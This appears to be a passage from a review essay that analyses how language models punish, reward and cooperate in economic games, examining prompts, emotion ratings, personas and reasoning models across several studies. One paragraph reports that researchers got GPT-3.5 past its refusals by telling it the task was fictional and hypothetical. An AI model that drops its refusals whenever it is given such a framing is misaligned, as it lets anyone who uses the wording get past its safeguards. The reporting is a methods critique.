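| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 99 | 88 |

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The two DeepSeek models went from rarely or never punishing an equal split to punishing about nine in ten splits of 16 to 14, and making the split more unequal than that made little difference. Wu and colleagues describe all the models as having such a threshold, but this fits o3-mini less well, since its punishment rate kept rising, from 65 to 90 percent.

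GPT-3.5 punished more than half of the players who had divided the money equally, so it does not fit the description either, and its high overall rate is poor evidence that it was enforcing fairness. People also punished equal splits, about 20 percent of the time when punishing was free. Some of them may have misunderstood the game or acted from spite, a wish to lower someone's payoff whatever that person did.

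The instructions may have helped to create the threshold. They said that giving exactly 15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other allocations "are not absolutely fair", and the DeepSeek models' punishment jumps at exactly that boundary. According to Wu and colleagues, people received equivalent instructions but still responded gradually, so the models may have applied a stated rule more literally than people do. Running the game without those two sentences would show whether the models' punishment still jumps there.

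As the cost of punishing rose from 0 to 9 points, punishment of unequal splits fell by 52 percentage points among people, 34 for o3-mini and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. It barely changed for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose, which suggests that it did not treat the cost as a reason to hold back.

Whether the reasoning models were less sensitive to price than people depends on the measure. As the price of punishing an unequal split rose from 0 to 9, o3-mini's odds of punishing fell from more than 100 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 in favour. The human odds fell from about 5 to 2 in favour to about 4 to 1 against, a smaller proportional change. In one of Wu and colleagues' regressions, which also uses odds, both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 responded slightly more steeply to price than people did. For a split of 16 to 14, o3-mini's punishment rate dropped from 99 to 35 percent as the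 price rose. The safer conclusion is that the models punished unequal splits more than people did at every price, not that price hardly mattered to them.

The paper also reports odds ratios, but the one for DeepSeek-V3 is wrong. It is listed as 8.4, whereas the reported coefficient of 18.33 corresponds to a ratio of about 90 million. Percentages are easier to interpret for a model that punishes nearly every unequal split.

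The personas do not account for the high rates. When Wu and colleagues removed them, o3-mini's punishment rate rose from 68 to 75 percent of all rounds, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 79 to 83 percent. The rates of the other two models changed by about one percentage point. A model that punished every unequal split and no equal ones would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83 percent, which is also DeepSeek-V3's rate without a persona.

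The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a different prompt from the other models because it refused more than 90 percent of requests without an added message. This message described it as a fictional participant in a hypothetical task with no real consequences. A model that accepts this description has little reason to save its points, so the added wording may partly explain GPT-3.5's odd response to price.

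### The link between reported feelings and punishment

Wu and colleagues asked their participants to rate their feelings twice in each round, once about the split and once after choosing. Each rating had two numbers from −100 to 100, one for how pleasant the feeling was and one for how intense. All four models rated unequal splits as more unpleasant than people did, by amounts ranging from 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 48 for DeepSeek-R1. All except GPT-3.5 also reported a larger improvement in mood after punishing than people did.

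Unpleasant feelings were associated with punishment in every group. With price held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3. It was weaker for people (−0.19) and GPT-3.5 (−0.10). The personas may have produced part of this link, because they included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. A model playing someone sensitive to injustice could report worse feelings and punish more often because both fit the character.

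To compare feelings with other influences, the researchers trained a separate program to predict each choice from the split's unfairness, its two ratings and the price. They then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. The ratings contributed 35 percent for people, 65 percent for o3-mini, 63 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 18 percent for GPT-3.5. Price contributed 31 percent for people and 11 to 28 percent for the models. The paper's claim that models put emotion ahead of cost is based largely on this analysis.

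However, people rated the split before they saw the price of punishment. The models received the split and the price in the same prompt, then wrote their ratings and their choice in a single reply, so a model could have decided to punish first and written ratings to match. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the same unequal split as more unpleasant when punishment cost more. If ratings partly reflect the price, the program cannot cleanly separate emotion from cost.

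Wu and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of unfairness on punishment ran through reported feelings. As the price of punishing rose, this share shrank for people but grew for the two reasoning models. They infer that emotion pushes these models towards punishment most strongly when punishing is expensive. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini punished 99 percent of unequal splits when punishing was free, so its choices varied too little for its reported feelings to predict them. It started to accept some splits only at higher prices, and its ratings could then predict which ones.

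### Asking about feelings raises punishment

A correlation cannot show that feelings change choices, so Wu and colleagues also ran the 60 rounds without asking the models for ratings. All four models punished more when they had to rate their feelings. In one regression, asking for ratings multiplied the odds of punishing by about 2 for o3-mini, 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. A second regression gave effects of different sizes but in the same direction for every model. An earlier version of the study, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, reported this effect only for the two reasoning models.

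Ratings also increased punishment among people. Seventy-six participants played five rounds without ratings, ten with them and five more without. They punished more in the rounds with ratings than in the first five, and their punishment stayed above its starting level after the ratings stopped. The effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations. It is hard to compare with the effect in models because the participants saw much more unequal splits, in which the second player received between 0.3 and 0.7 yuan out of 3.

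Wu and colleagues conclude that an emotion-like state guides the models' choices, and that the request makes this state more active. They argue that the link between emotion and punishment cannot merely be a pattern from the training text, because the experiment changed the request directly. They also distinguish their experiment from those that give a model an emotion to act on. In one of these, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026), negative emotions made models judge the same conduct more harshly.

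The rival explanation is that the model infers from the request what kind of answer the researcher expects. In human writing, a question about how someone feels about an unfair deal often leads to anger and then punishment. A model that had learned this sequence would punish more after the question whether or not it had any internal state resembling anger. Both explanations predict the experiment's finding that the request changes the choice.

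The wording of the prompt makes the rival explanation more plausible. When Wu and colleagues asked for ratings, they included a sample reply to show the format. It contained a pleasantness rating of −33 for the split, a choice to punish, and a pleasantness rating of 24 afterward, so the models saw an example of an unhappy observer who punished and felt better. When they didn't ask for ratings, the prompt listed both choices as valid and then gave punishment as the example, without mentioning feelings. The two conditions differed in the example as well as in whether the prompt asked for ratings.

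The order of writing may also matter. After an ordinary model writes a strongly negative rating, it predicts its choice from text that includes that rating, whereas a reasoning model can choose before it writes the rating. This would help explain why GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 responded most to the request and o3-mini least, although DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, responded more than o3-mini.

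DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained more words associated with anger and disgust before it punished than before it accepted, as one would expect if emotion guided the choice. It also contained more words about unfairness, and the two kinds of words tended to appear together. The word counts can't show whether the model punished because it was angry or because it had judged the split unfair and described that judgement in angry language.

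### What the arithmetic control excludes

The researchers tested whether the effect might come from the rating task itself rather than from emotion. They had 66 other people solve simple sums, such as 10 + 40, and click the answers on the same kind of grid that the first group had used to rate their feelings. These people did not punish significantly more while doing the sums than they had before, and they punished less than the people who rated their feelings.

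For people, this makes it unlikely that the extra punishment came from pausing, using the grid or playing more rounds. It does not rule out that participants guessed what the researchers wanted, because doing a sum would not lead anyone to think the researchers expected anger.

Wu and colleagues report the arithmetic control only for people, so it doesn't rule out other explanations for the models' behavior. Writing any two numbers before choosing might have changed the models' answers, and the sample reply might have too. A better test would give models the arithmetic task in the same format and vary whether the sample reply punished or accepted. It could also have models rate their feelings only after choosing, which would keep the question in the prompt but prevent a written rating from influencing the choice.

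### Whether newer models punish less

Wu and colleagues compare their results to child development. In their account, early models respond crudely, later ones respond strongly to emotion, and reasoning models begin to weigh the cost as adults do. Four models are too few to establish such a sequence, and the release dates do not follow it. They place o3-mini at the most advanced stage, but it came out in January 2025, almost two months before the version of DeepSeek-V3 that they place at an earlier stage. The ranking also depends on the measure. o3-mini's balance of emotion and cost was closest to the human one on the measure they prefer, which allows for how much people vary, but DeepSeek-V3's was closest by simple distance.

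The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models punish less than ordinary ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 punished 93 percent of unequal splits, compared with 98 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning model o3-mini punished 82 percent, compared with 92 percent for GPT-3.5. Both reasoning models still punished far more than people. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning across six cooperation and punishment games, and also found that the reasoning models enforced norms less. It is not known whether the reasoning models in use in December 2026 would still punish a 16 to 14 split.

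## The view that models are reluctant to punish

Two findings suggest that models are reluctant to punish. In Wu and colleagues' game, an observer could only punish or do nothing, but in a game that also allows rewards, most models spend far more on rewards than on punishment, whereas people mostly punish. In several other games, models trained to reason punish less often than comparable ordinary models, apparently to keep their money.

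The two main studies behind this view tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their findings support a narrower conclusion. A model that prefers rewarding to punishing may still punish regularly, and reasoning consistently reduces punishment only when the model itself is the victim.

### Rewards in place of punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiment between January and March 2025. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Every copy had 20 tokens to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could spend another 20 tokens on rewards and punishments, while members of the other group kept the extra 20.

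The team ran most models five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at its high setting. The setting (low, medium or high) controls how much o3-mini reasons before it answers.

The table compares the models with the people in Gürerk's experiment. Free riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is an estimate, explained below, of how many punishment tokens each member of the sanctioning group spent per round.

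| Player | Punishments per reward | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group (%) | Free riding (%) | Estimated punishment tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.66 | 18.3 (sanctioning group only) | 92.9 (at the end) | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 13.7 | 98 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 14.3 | 98 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 18.7 | 100 | 0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 14.9 | 59 | 0 | 3.2 |
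| o1-preview (one run) | 0.08 | 9.2 | 48 | 51 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 5.4 | 28 | 69 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini, low | 0.22 | 9.3 | 43 | 7 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, medium | 0.71 | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 0.88 | 12.6 | 70 | 30 | 3.8 |

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, the reverse of the human pattern. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people in the sanctioning group, but it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that capable models can reach human levels of cooperation in a different way. They question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour friendly exchanges.

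Rewards make sense for a group that wants to earn as much as possible, because a reward token passes from one player to another and the group loses nothing. Each punishment token takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the group loses 4.

Rewards can also make free riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or 0.23, to the contributor, so a player gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six players spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, which would cancel that gain at a total cost to the group of 24. Giving 16 reward tokens to each contributor and none to the free rider would also cancel the gain, at no cost to the group. But the group has to keep paying rewards every round, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

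### A low ratio can hide regular punishment

Rewards encourage contributions only if free riders do not receive them. In one run, Llama decided to "reward all agents equally" because everyone had contributed the maximum. If seven players each give 3 tokens to each of the others, every player spends 18 and receives 18, and nobody's earnings change. The experimenters would still count 126 rewards. If each player also spent 1 token on punishment, the ratio of punishments to rewards would be 0.06, the same as Llama's. A ratio that low can therefore result from many rewards as well as from rare punishment.

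The average payoffs give a rough estimate of how much the models punished. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens and rewards only move tokens between players, so without punishment the average player would earn 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution. For Llama, that would be 51.2 tokens per round, but its players earned an average of 46.8. Since each punishment token destroys 4 tokens, the missing 4.4 correspond to about 1.1 punishment tokens per player per round. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for every model, divided by the share of choices that favoured the sanctioning group.

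These estimates are upper limits, because they would also count other losses as punishment, such as a reward sent to a player number that does not exist. In the Llama run the paper quotes, the copies had not punished anyone by round 13, so any punishment by Llama must have come mostly in other runs. But the estimates do show a difference between GPT-4o, which almost never punished, and GPT-4o-mini, which may have spent about 3 punishment tokens per member per round.

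Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the ordinary models had less to punish. None of the four ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas Gürerk's participants faced many free riders in the early rounds. Even willing punishers have little reason to punish in a group without free riders. A fairer test would place a programmed free rider in each group and measure how the models respond.

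The models' explanations suggest why some held back from punishing. The team used GPT-4o to sort the explanations by type. In the four ordinary models, 31 percent of the explanations for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper, reports a similar worry in a public goods game with punishment. A copy of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, declined to punish in the first round because doing so "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". It planned to watch for repeated free riding before deciding whether to punish.

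Changing the price or strength of punishment did not affect Llama's contributions much. It contributed 18.5 tokens when a punishment cost 3 tokens and 18.8 when a punishment removed only 1, although the team ran each variation only once. Llama evidently did not need a strong threat of punishment to keep contributing.

### Free riding and punishing by reasoning models

Among the models tested, o1-mini was the clearest free rider. It contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions and chose the sanctioning group only 28 percent of the time. Its explanations for its contributions referred to free riding 28 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the ordinary models.

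One copy of o1-mini explained that it joined the sanctioning group in round 1 hoping to encourage contributions. It put in 10 tokens and later recorded a payoff of −10.71 for that round, which it blamed on punishment by the others. For its payoff to fall that low, the others must have assigned it at least eight punishment tokens, even if it had spent all 20 of its own sanctioning tokens. Copies of o1-mini were therefore willing to punish one another. The punished copy responded by moving to the group without sanctions in round 2, where it contributed nothing, and by round 6 it had settled on free riding.

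The table exaggerates the gap between o1-mini and people. The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only the sanctioning group, while people in the other group contributed 2.9. The o1-mini average of 5.4 covers both groups, and its copies usually chose the group without sanctions. The wording of the rules also mattered somewhat. When the team presented the game as a community project, free riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 percent in a single run.

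The reasoning models in this experiment contributed less than the ordinary models but relied relatively more on punishment, so their free riding does not imply that they avoid punishing. All three, at every setting, gave more punishments per reward than GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. GPT-4o-mini was the only ordinary model with a ratio in the upper part of the reasoning models' range. For o3-mini, the ratio rose from 0.22 at the low setting to 0.71 at medium and 0.88 at high, although the figure for high comes from one run. The estimated amounts also do not show reasoning models punishing less.

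### Three punishment games with and without reasoning

The evidence that reasoning reduces punishment comes mainly from Li and Shirado. They tested five families of models and ran every game 100 times per model. For OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they compared an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, they turned reasoning on and off in the same model. The Claude and Qwen tests isolate the effect of reasoning better, because two separate models may differ in other ways too.

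In the ultimatum game, the partner had 100 points to divide, and the model stated the smallest offer it would accept.

In the second-party game, both players started with 100 points and could give 50 to the other player, who would receive double that amount. In the scenario given in the prompt, the model had given and its partner had not, which left the model with 50 points and its partner with 200. The model could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner.

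In the third-party game, one player took points from another. The victim lost 50 points and the taker gained 30. The model, as an observer, could spend 6 of its 100 points to remove the taker's gain.

The table gives the average minimum as a percentage of the 100 points. The next column converts it into the parameter *a*, which measures dislike of being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. The last two columns count punishments in 100 trials.

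| Model | Minimum offer accepted (%) | Implied a | Punished as victim | Punished as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 0.13 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 0.08 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 0.09 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 0.13 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 0.39 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1 | 0.34 | 92 | 97 |
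| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 22.1 | 0.40 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 0.61 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 21.2 | 0.37 | 57 | 59 |

Reasoning reduced second-party punishment in all five model families, by between 9 and 39 punishments per 100 trials. It did not always reduce third-party punishment, which fell sharply for OpenAI, Google and Qwen but rose from 95 to 100 for DeepSeek and from 97 to 100 for Claude. These two increases were small because the non-reasoning models already punished almost every time.

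The ultimatum game results were mixed too. Reasoning raised the minimum acceptable offer for DeepSeek and Claude and lowered it for the other three, but only Qwen's decrease was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Every model, including those with reasoning, punished in more than half of its trials in both roles, except that GPT-4o and o1 did not when they were victims. Li and Shirado compared the models only with one another, so their results don't show whether any model punishes less than people do.

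The order of the options may also have affected the rates, because the prompts always listed punishment as option A. Li and Shirado acknowledge that models may favour an answer because of its position. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that swapping the order of two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in the open model Qwen3-14B. If reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the order of the options, the model could choose option A less often without any change in its attitude to punishment.

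Li and Shirado also told the models that future interaction was uncertain, so a model might have punished in the hope of better treatment later, rather than accepting a loss with no expected gain.

### GPT-4o as victim and as observer

GPT-4o punished 13 times in 100 when it was the victim and 98 times in 100 when it was an observer. The price of punishing and the position of the punishment option cannot explain the difference, because both were the same in the two games. Removing 30 points cost 6 points in each.

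Inequity aversion predicts the opposite pattern. As a victim, the model is 150 points behind its partner, and giving up 6 points to punish narrows the gap by 24, to 126. Punishing is therefore worthwhile for any player whose a is above 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25.

An observer compares its payoff with both the taker's and the victim's. Paying 6 points to punish cuts its distance behind the taker from 30 points to 6 and its lead over the victim from 50 to 44. Fehr and Schmidt average these gaps, so the benefit of punishing is 12a + 3b, where a is the dislike of being behind and b is the dislike of being ahead. With b at the pooled human mean of 0.331, the benefit exceeds the 6-point cost only when a is above about 0.42. A player who disliked unequal payoffs would therefore punish more readily as a victim than as an observer.

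The two games differ in other ways that might affect GPT-4o's choices. The partner in the second-party game only fails to give away its own points, while the taker in the third-party game steals points and destroys 20 in the process. GPT-4o may be much more willing to punish theft than a lack of generosity. The cost of punishing is also a larger share of the victim's 50 remaining points than of the observer's 100. Finally, the victim's partner can also impose a penalty, which could deter the victim from punishing if it expects escalation.

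These differences did not affect the other four ordinary models in the same way, and each of them punished at least 90 times in both roles. Only GPT-4o showed the gap in this comparison, so it is not evidence that models in general are reluctant to punish on their own behalf. To find the cause, researchers could change only the model's role or only the offence.

When the losses are its own, GPT-4o fits the view that models are reluctant to punish. It rarely punished as a victim in Li and Shirado's game and almost never punished in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups, although nobody in those groups was free riding. In Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game, it always accepted an offer of $1 out of $100. But as an observer, it was among the models that punished most.

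### Minimum offers do not predict punishment

Fehr and Schmidt's rejection threshold is a ÷ (1 + 2a). If s is the minimum acceptable share, solving for a gives

a = s ÷ (1 − 2s)

A minimum of 10 percent therefore implies an a of 0.125, and DeepSeek-R1's minimum of 21.9 percent implies 0.219 ÷ 0.562, or 0.39. DeepSeek-R1 falls within Nunnari and Pozzi's interval for the human mean, 0.302 to 0.642, as do Claude and Qwen with and without reasoning. The other five models fall well below it.

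These conversions describe a typical answer rather than a stable preference, because some models gave widely varying minimums. The standard deviation for o1 was 14.2 percentage points around a mean of 6.8, which suggests that most of its answers were close to zero and a few were much higher. Applying the formula to each answer and then averaging the results would give a different value of a.

The implied values also fail to predict the models' behavior in the other games. A victim should pay to punish only if its a is above 0.25, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an a of 0.11, did so in all 100 trials. DeepSeek-V3 accepted offers as low, on average, as GPT-4o did, but still punished 90 times as a victim. Either these models object to the partner's conduct as well as to the unequal payoffs, or they treat stating a minimum differently from choosing between two actions. A low minimum acceptable offer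 is therefore weak evidence that a model would be reluctant to punish elsewhere.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Li and Shirado interpret their results as "calculated greed", a phrase from research on people who cooperate quickly but act selfishly after reflection. In an earlier version of the study, they argue that o1 withdraws from both cooperation and punishment because each costs money, and that it is not trying to harm anyone. This account fits o1 well. It cooperated in 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by keeping its points whatever the other does, and in 20 of 100 public goods games, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95 and 96.

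The researchers also showed that reasoning can cause the fall in cooperation. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when they asked for 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 58 percent. They did not repeat this experiment with punishment. For OpenAI's models, the claim that reasoning reduces punishment is based on comparing GPT-4o with o1, which may also differ in other aspects of their training.

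Self-interest explains the results for some families better than others. Qwen3-30B became less cooperative and less punitive in every game when it reasoned, as this explanation predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits less well, because it kept spending points to help others and to punish on their behalf when it reasoned. Reasoning did reduce its giving in the dictator game from 41 to 32 percent of its points, and its punishment as a victim from 92 to 74. But its cooperation fell only from 100 to 96 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 99 to 93 in the public goods game, and as an observer it spent points to punish every time.

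A model's generosity is an unreliable guide to how much it punishes, even when the model does not use reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but when it was told that its partner had failed to give, it punished the partner in 90 of 100 trials. It thus punished others for conduct much like its own.

The effect of reasoning on punishment can depend on the measure. Reasoning lowers the rate of second-party punishment in every family that Li and Shirado tested, but it has no consistent effect on third-party punishment or minimum offers. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, reasoning is associated with a higher ratio of punishments to rewards. DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 as an observer here but slightly less in *Outraged AI*. The claim that reasoning models keep their money is well supported for contributions and for punishment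 by victims, but not for punishment in general.

### Evidence from 2026

Studies published in 2026 test parts of this view, but they use different games. The closest follow-up on newer models, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four one-shot games. The newer models nearly always chose the selfish action whether or not they had been trained to reason, so the gap in cooperation between ordinary and reasoning models had largely disappeared. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

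Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which the selfish action does in these games. They also asked almost all the models to reason step by step. GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game was far below the 96 percent that Li and Shirado recorded without either instruction, so the prompt probably accounts for some of the selfishness. Players could not give up points to reduce another player's points, so the games cannot show whether newer models punish less. The researchers almost never found concern about unequal payoffs in the models' reasoning.

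Newer reasoning models do retaliate against partners who exploit them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Refusing to cooperate with an exploiter usually saves a player money, so this retaliation is not costly punishment. A model could consistently retaliate this way and still refuse to pay to fine another player.

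Bin Tareaf's tests of 12 open models, published in August 2026, are direct evidence against a general reluctance to punish. Most were small models from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Four copies of a model played a ten-round public goods game in which they could spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player, with no option to give rewards. For the median model, copies punished at least once in 97 percent of runs, and the median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per player per round. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished.

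These results suggest that many models prefer rewards when they have the choice but will use punishment when it is the only sanction available. The comparison is indirect, because Bin Tareaf did not test the same models as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. A direct test would give the same model both versions of the game. *Bias Cascade* (2026) also reports a public goods simulation in which players used punishment in every run. In the run it describes in detail, they punished at the start and then stopped, while contributions stayed up.

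Counts of punishment can also be too low for technical reasons. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a program converted free-text answers into numbers of punishment points, and it could miss punishments that were worded unusually. A study that records missing answers as zero will make models look more reluctant to punish than they are.

Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game can help show whether a model that accepts low offers does so for the money. In one version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so accepting anything lower meant losing money. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only model in the study that had been trained to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Its acceptance of low offers in the ordinary game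 is therefore weak evidence of greed or forgiveness, since it did not respond to the money at all. By contrast, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected almost every offer in the ordinary version, where rejecting always cost them money.

A marketplace experiment gives weaker evidence that models are reluctant to punish. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 produce and trade goods for 200 rounds. The prompt told the traders to care only about their own earnings. In one version, a trader could spend 1 point to remove 3 from anyone who took goods without paying. This version produced the lowest earnings of the eight tested, and the researchers concluded that traders left the cost of punishment to others.

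Ng and Shen's earnings figures do not fit well with the view that the traders were reluctant to punish. If nobody paid for punishment, the market should have performed about as well as the version without it. But in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added any programmed cheats, honest traders earned an average of 189 points with punishment available and 318 without. Heavy punishment would explain part of that loss, because every point spent on it destroys 4 in total. Fewer trades could also explain it, as could chance, since Ng and Shen ran each version only once.

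## The view that the prompt decides

Some studies find that language models punish harshly, while others find that they punish leniently or much as people do. These studies also used different prompts, and some researchers think the prompts explain most of the disagreement. On this view, a language model continues a text about a character in a situation, and if the prompt makes that character vengeful or sad, the model writes what such a character would do. The model has no tendency to punish of its own, so a punishment rate reflects the prompt more than the model.

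If the prompt decides how a model behaves, changing the prompt while keeping the game fixed should change behaviour a great deal, and different models given the same prompt should behave alike. Researchers have found many large effects of the prompt, although most come from games in which nobody can pay to punish. But models often behave very differently under the same prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

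### Personality

The most direct evidence on rejection comes from older models. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models a personality and had them respond to offers of a share of 10 dollars. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study varied agreeableness (trust and concern for others) and openness (curiosity and willingness to try new things), two traits from a standard psychological scheme, across nine levels each. A prompt listed adjectives linked to the trait and set their strength with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". The study ran every combination of personality and offer 50 times.

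In all seven models, more agreeable characters accepted more offers and more open characters rejected more. In the 2007 study of people that Zakazov and colleagues used for comparison, both traits were associated with accepting unfair offers. The prompt therefore changed the models' rejection rate, but for openness the change was opposite to the human pattern. In every model except GPT-4, raising a trait by one level also sometimes moved acceptance against the overall trend.

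A second experiment suggests how the models interpret the adjectives. The researchers had three of the models continue a story based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Agreeable people tend to go further in this experiment, perhaps because they dislike refusing a request, but the agreeable characters written by the models stopped earlier. With GPT-4o, the most agreeable teacher stopped at about step 6 on average, while a teacher with no stated personality reached about step 29. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. If so, the models wrote what a kind character would do, which may differ from what agreeable people do.

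The models also differed before the researchers added any personality. GPT-3.5 rejected offers more often than people did, except when the offer was zero, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them less often than people did. The other four were closer to people but switched more abruptly from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting as the offer rose. All seven played the same game under the same instructions, so these differences must come from the models.

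### Social roles

A role in a prompt can give a model goals as well as a character. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, assigned roles such as "ruthless equities trader" and "selfless philanthropist" to three versions of GPT-3.5, which then played the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models in altruistic and cooperative roles gave and cooperated most, those in selfish and competitive roles least, and those in a control role fell in between. But the data convincingly supported only three of the researchers' ten hypotheses about how models would play in these roles. The roles changed general levels of generosity more reliably than they produced the finer patterns the researchers predicted.

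Some models behave the same way in most settings and very differently in one. Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, who presented the same games as meetings between chief executives, industry leaders, colleagues or friends. GPT-3.5 responded to all these settings, but in the prisoner's dilemma GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate with friends and at the minimum rate in the other three settings.

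Roles also affected bargaining when Yadav and colleagues told each player in a multi-round game to be greedy, fair or selfless. They ran 300 games for each pairing across six models. Two fair players always reached a deal, nearly always on the first offer. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder reached a deal in 95 percent of games, and two greedy players in 93.7 percent.

Greed therefore led to more haggling but rarely to mutual loss. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to begin by keeping at least 70 percent and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60 percent, but one of them gave way in all but about 19 of the 300 games between two greedy players. In those games, they failed to agree and both lost the money.

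In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected their analysis of whether players stayed in role. In the corrected version, players almost always chose a strategy that matched their role, such as "proposing greedily", but the amounts that greedy and selfless players proposed or accepted still fell short of what the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models reluctant to act out extreme roles. If so, the prompt determines whether a model acts greedily or selflessly, but training limits how extreme its behaviour becomes.

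Detailed characters can have even less effect. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, including a selfish charmer, a forgiving woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her, and a man who retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, with each player choosing to split or steal in every round. Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent.

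Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B cooperated consistently at both temperatures tested, choosing to split in every round of most sessions. Two Gemma models varied more. Characters that the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. Analytical characters were the most likely to exploit their partner, although there were only two of them.

The partner rarely stole from a player who split, so the vengeful character had little to avenge. The game also offered no costly punishment, since stealing from a partner who steals earns more than splitting. Using a partner that stole on a fixed schedule would show whether a vengeful persona matters.

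### Induced emotion

Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* rejected more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust. The instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B was the exception among the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 models tested, as its rejections rose less or fell. To induce an emotion, the researchers told the model to pretend it felt that emotion and gave it sample texts written in the same tone, adjusting the strength with words such as "highly". They also used a second method that altered the model's internal activity directly. Each model then responded to all 47 whole-dollar offers below half in pots of 5 to 15 dollars.

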